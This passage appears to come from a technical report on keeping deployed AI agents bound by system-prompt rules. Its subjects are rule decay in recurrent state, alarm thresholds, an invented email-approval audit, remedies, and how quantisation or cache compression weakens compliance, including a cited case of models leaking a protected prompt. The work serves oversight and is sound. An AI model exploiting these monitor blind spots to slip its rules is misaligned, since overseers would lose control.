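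Successive checks on a slow head aren't independent, because most of its state carries over from one check to the next, so the false-alarm rate per run is probably lower than 63%. To measure it, the overseer can record the highest alarm score in each of several hundred clean runs, and can then choose a threshold that only 1% of those runs exceed.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Repeating a thirty-token rule unnecessarily does little harm. But if each alarm stops the agent and calls a person, and only 3% are real, the person will probably start to ignore them.

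### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agent runs on a hybrid model with 1,728 recurrent heads, each with a 128 by 128 state. Its system prompt contains one prohibition, against emailing anyone outside the company without approval. The agent then reads 100,000 tokens of documents and tool output.

The logs show that 1,690 heads keep less than a millionth of the rule. The other 38 resemble a head with an average gate of 0.99998, a write strength of 0.6 on the rule's tokens and a write strength of 0.001 on later ones. Treating later keys as random, the auditor calculates:

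- Gate share: 0.99998^100,000 = 0.135
- Share left after erasure: (1 − 0.001/128)^100,000 = 0.458
- Survival factor: 0.135 × 0.458 = 0.062
- Rule's part of the readout: 0.6 × 0.062 = 0.037 of the original value
- Crosstalk from later writes: about 0.012

Only 6% of the write survives, but that remainder is three times as strong as the crosstalk, so the rule should still be readable in these heads. The cosine would be about 0.95, even though the raw self-recall error of 0.96 would suggest an almost complete loss. This result depends heavily on later writes being weak. With a later write strength of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the crosstalk would be about 1,900 times as strong as the rule.

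Next, the auditor tests behaviour with 300 different transcripts per condition, and swaps states just before the decision.

| Condition | Agent asks for approval |
|---|---|
| No rule in the context | 15% |
| Rule at the start, short transcript | 95% |
| Rule at the start, 100,000 tokens | 62% |
| Rule at the start and again just before the task | 94% |
| Only the recurrent state comes from the context with the rule | 24% |
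| Only the attention cache comes from the context with the rule | 55% |

The early rule has (62 − 15)/(94 − 15), or 59%, of the effect of a fresh copy. In separate branches, the agent states the rule correctly 97% of the time, so it can retrieve the rule but only partly applies it. The state alone adds 9 percentage points to the baseline and the cache alone adds 40. The 38 slow heads may hold the rule as predicted, but the agent hardly uses them for this decision.

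Protecting the state would therefore help little, and an alarm based on the state would miss many failures. The auditor recommends repeating the rule whenever the agent opens the email tool. That still leaves a 6% violation rate, which would mean about a 95% chance of at least one violation over 50 outside emails. So the company also programs the email tool to reject outside addresses without a recorded approval. The reminder now mainly reduces the number of rejected emails, and the overseer tests copies of the agent to check that the reminder still works.

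### Restoring an instruction

Repeating the instruction is the simplest remedy and needs no access to the model's internals. It writes the instruction to every recurrent layer's state again and adds new entries to every attention layer's cache. A thirty-token reminder every 5,000 tokens lengthens the context by only 0.6%, but the timing matters more than the number of reminders. In a head with a half-life of 570 tokens, a reminder from 5,000 tokens ago has lost 99.8% of its strength. A reminder just before the relevant action avoids this loss, if the software can recognise the action.

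The evidence for reminders in recurrent models is indirect, and the closest comes from a test of instruction order in two transformers. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B a system prompt containing a task instruction and a ban on revealing the prompt. After they removed part of the attention cache, the models usually gave priority to whichever instruction came last.

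Another remedy is to keep the rule in the attention cache. In the same experiments, when the ban on revealing the prompt came before the task instruction, some compression methods kept most of the task instruction's entries but deleted more of the ban's. The models still followed the task instruction but revealed the prompt. Exempting chosen tokens from deletion, or deleting equally from both parts, reduced the leaks with little harm to the task. For a thirty-token rule, the extra memory is negligible. In a model with sparse attention, the selector would also have to pick these tokens at each step.

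But a hybrid may not use the entries it keeps. Afendulev and colleagues' models almost never followed a language instruction from the cache alone. Keeping the entries is therefore most promising when a state swap has already shown that the cache carries the rule's effect, as in the invented audit.

McDermott and colleagues use self-recall error to decide which pairs to store separately. Their method works on transformers converted to linear attention, in which each head also applies ordinary attention to a short window of recent tokens. When a pair leaves the window, the method calculates its self-recall error. The pairs with the largest errors go into a small cache that attention can still read, and the rest go into the recurrent state.

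The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a pass key in 4,000 tokens from 0.6% to 97.4%. Part of that gain came from a larger cache, but most came from choosing pairs by their error, since accuracy was only 8.8% when the same 512 entries held just the most recent tokens. In a smaller test with 512 tokens of text, choosing pairs by error gave 99.0% accuracy, while other criteria gave 10.6% to 52.0%. On ten harder tasks with 4,000 tokens, the method averaged 45.2%, compared with 6.7% for a larger window and 91.7% for the original transformer.

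These results are good evidence that self-recall error identifies pairs the state stores badly, but they don't show that the method would keep a rule for 100,000 tokens. Once a pair has gone into the state, the method never moves it back to the cache, even if later text corrupts it. So an ordinary-looking rule could end up in the state while an odd but useless string stays in the cache. An overseer could instead reserve cache entries for the rule's tokens. In a head with d = 128, thirty pairs take 7,680 numbers, nearly half the size of the state. The recurrent layers in Qwen and Kimi models have no attention window to read such a cache, so they would probably need further training.

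Tuning the initial state builds a behaviour into the memory before the model reads anything. Young stored the tuned states of Qwen3.5-4B in a file of about 48 MB, and they added no computation while the model ran. On the programming test, tuning the state improved the score by 10.8 percentage points more than LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. It also improved results on two mathematics tests by 4.8 and 2.8 points, but had no effect on writing database queries.

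A tuned initial state decays and gets erased like any other early write, so it probably won't prevent fading. A variant that adds a learned matrix at every token doesn't have this problem. In a direct comparison, it improved programming scores by 27.1 points, against 23.5 for the initial state alone, though it adds computation at each step. Young tested neither version on keeping an instruction. Both would need training examples of the desired behaviour, and every change to the rule could require retraining. Tuning therefore suits a permanent habit, such as caution about outside email, better than a list of approved addresses.

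### Why serving changes need a new audit

To reduce costs, companies often change how they store or process a model's memory without changing its weights. They usually judge the change by average benchmark scores. If a rule matters in one request out of 1,000 and the change makes the agent break it every time, the average success rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to skip deep layers while reading a prompt. Their method uses the output of a shallower layer to estimate what the skipped layers would have written. In an untrained version for GLM-5.3-Flash, stopping at layer 27 raised the average prediction loss by 0.045 nats per token, which was within their limit. But the model copied only 269 long identifiers, compared with 595 for the original. Because one wrong token ruins an identifier but hardly changes the average loss,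 they added a separate copying test and chose a deeper layer.

Other studies change the recurrent state directly. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores it with fewer bits per number (quantisation). *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) keeps only a fixed set of directions chosen in advance. *SINKSTATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly discards the weakest components during a run. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts one model's memory for use by another, so that a larger model can take over a conversation without reprocessing it.

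| Change | Average result | Results on particular tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 8-bit states in Qwen3.8-27B (Yao and colleagues) | 80.6% → 71.9% | MATH-500: 97.6% → 97.0%; IFBench: 53.7% → 41.0% |
| States a quarter of the size in OLMo Hybrid 7B (Wan and colleagues) | 60.1% → 61.6% | Separate test of retrieval among several keys at 32,000 tokens: 97.9% → 85.4% |
| Weak components removed in four hybrids (Jiang and colleagues) | +0.3 points | Between −1.6 and +2.6 points |
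| Memory moved from Qwen3.5-4B to 27B (Cai and colleagues) | 89.9% of the larger model's scores | From 81.1% on MMLU to 94.6% on HellaSwag |

The 8-bit result is the most worrying for instructions, because IFBench tests whether a model follows precise constraints on its answer. MATH-500 alone would not have shown the damage, but harder mathematics tests did, with accuracy on AIME 2026 falling from 87.7% to 78.5%. The effect varies between models, since the same change raised the IFBench score of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B from 38.7% to 41.7%.

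Quantisation is especially risky for old instructions because a head retains rounding errors in the same way that it retains stored text. If E is the accumulated error and ε is the new rounding error, then in this report's notation

Eₜ = αₜEₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + εₜ

Recurrent heads that decay slowly retain an early rule for longer, but they also retain the errors that obscure it. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between a head's half-life and its accumulated error under 6-bit storage across the 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B.

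Their own method gives more bits to long-lived heads and finer resolution to parts of the state that strongly affect the output. With about 6 bits per number, the quantised model scored 54.4% on IFBench, slightly above the original, and found every hidden item in 128,000 tokens of text. This is good evidence that careful quantisation can avoid the losses in the table. However, the method uses short Wikipedia texts to measure which parts matter, so a part that the model reads only when an outside email comes up could look unimportant.

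Removing weak components carries a similar risk. For Qwen models, Jiang and colleagues remove components smaller than 1% of the strongest one. In the invented audit, if the strongest component had a size of 5, the threshold would be 0.05, and a component that held only the rule's remaining 0.037 would be deleted. Jiang and colleagues found small losses on long texts, but they tested retrieval of items hidden in 16,000 tokens.

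When memory is transferred between models, a more accurate copy of the state isn't always more useful. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a correction cut the error in the transferred recurrent states by 72%, but the model's predictions moved further from those it made after reading the text. They also report that transfers from the 9-billion-parameter model kept 94.1% of the larger model's scores. This figure is less certain than it appears, because the paper describes full test sets but the printed accuracies are consistent with samples of 192 or 228 questions.

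*LatentPort* (2026) shows that such a transfer can carry information about a specific document. When a 9-billion-parameter model received a 4-billion-parameter model's memory of the right context, its loss was 0.948 nats per token lower than with a memory of the wrong context. But a model could gain that much from the document's topic and style even if the memory had lost one of its rules.

None of the studies that change the recurrent state tested whether an agent still follows an early rule after a long context. Several used instruction tests such as IFEval and IFBench, but these check constraints in the current request, and the studies' long-context tests check retrieval. Chen, Geh and colleagues tested whether particular system instructions survive compression, but only in transformers' attention caches.

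After a serving change, an auditor can run the old and new versions on the same transcripts, starting with the longest behavioural test and the rarest rules. If compliance falls, a state swap can show whether the damage is in the recurrent state or the attention cache. Alarm thresholds need resetting even if compliance stays the same, because rounding or compression changes the readouts they depend on.
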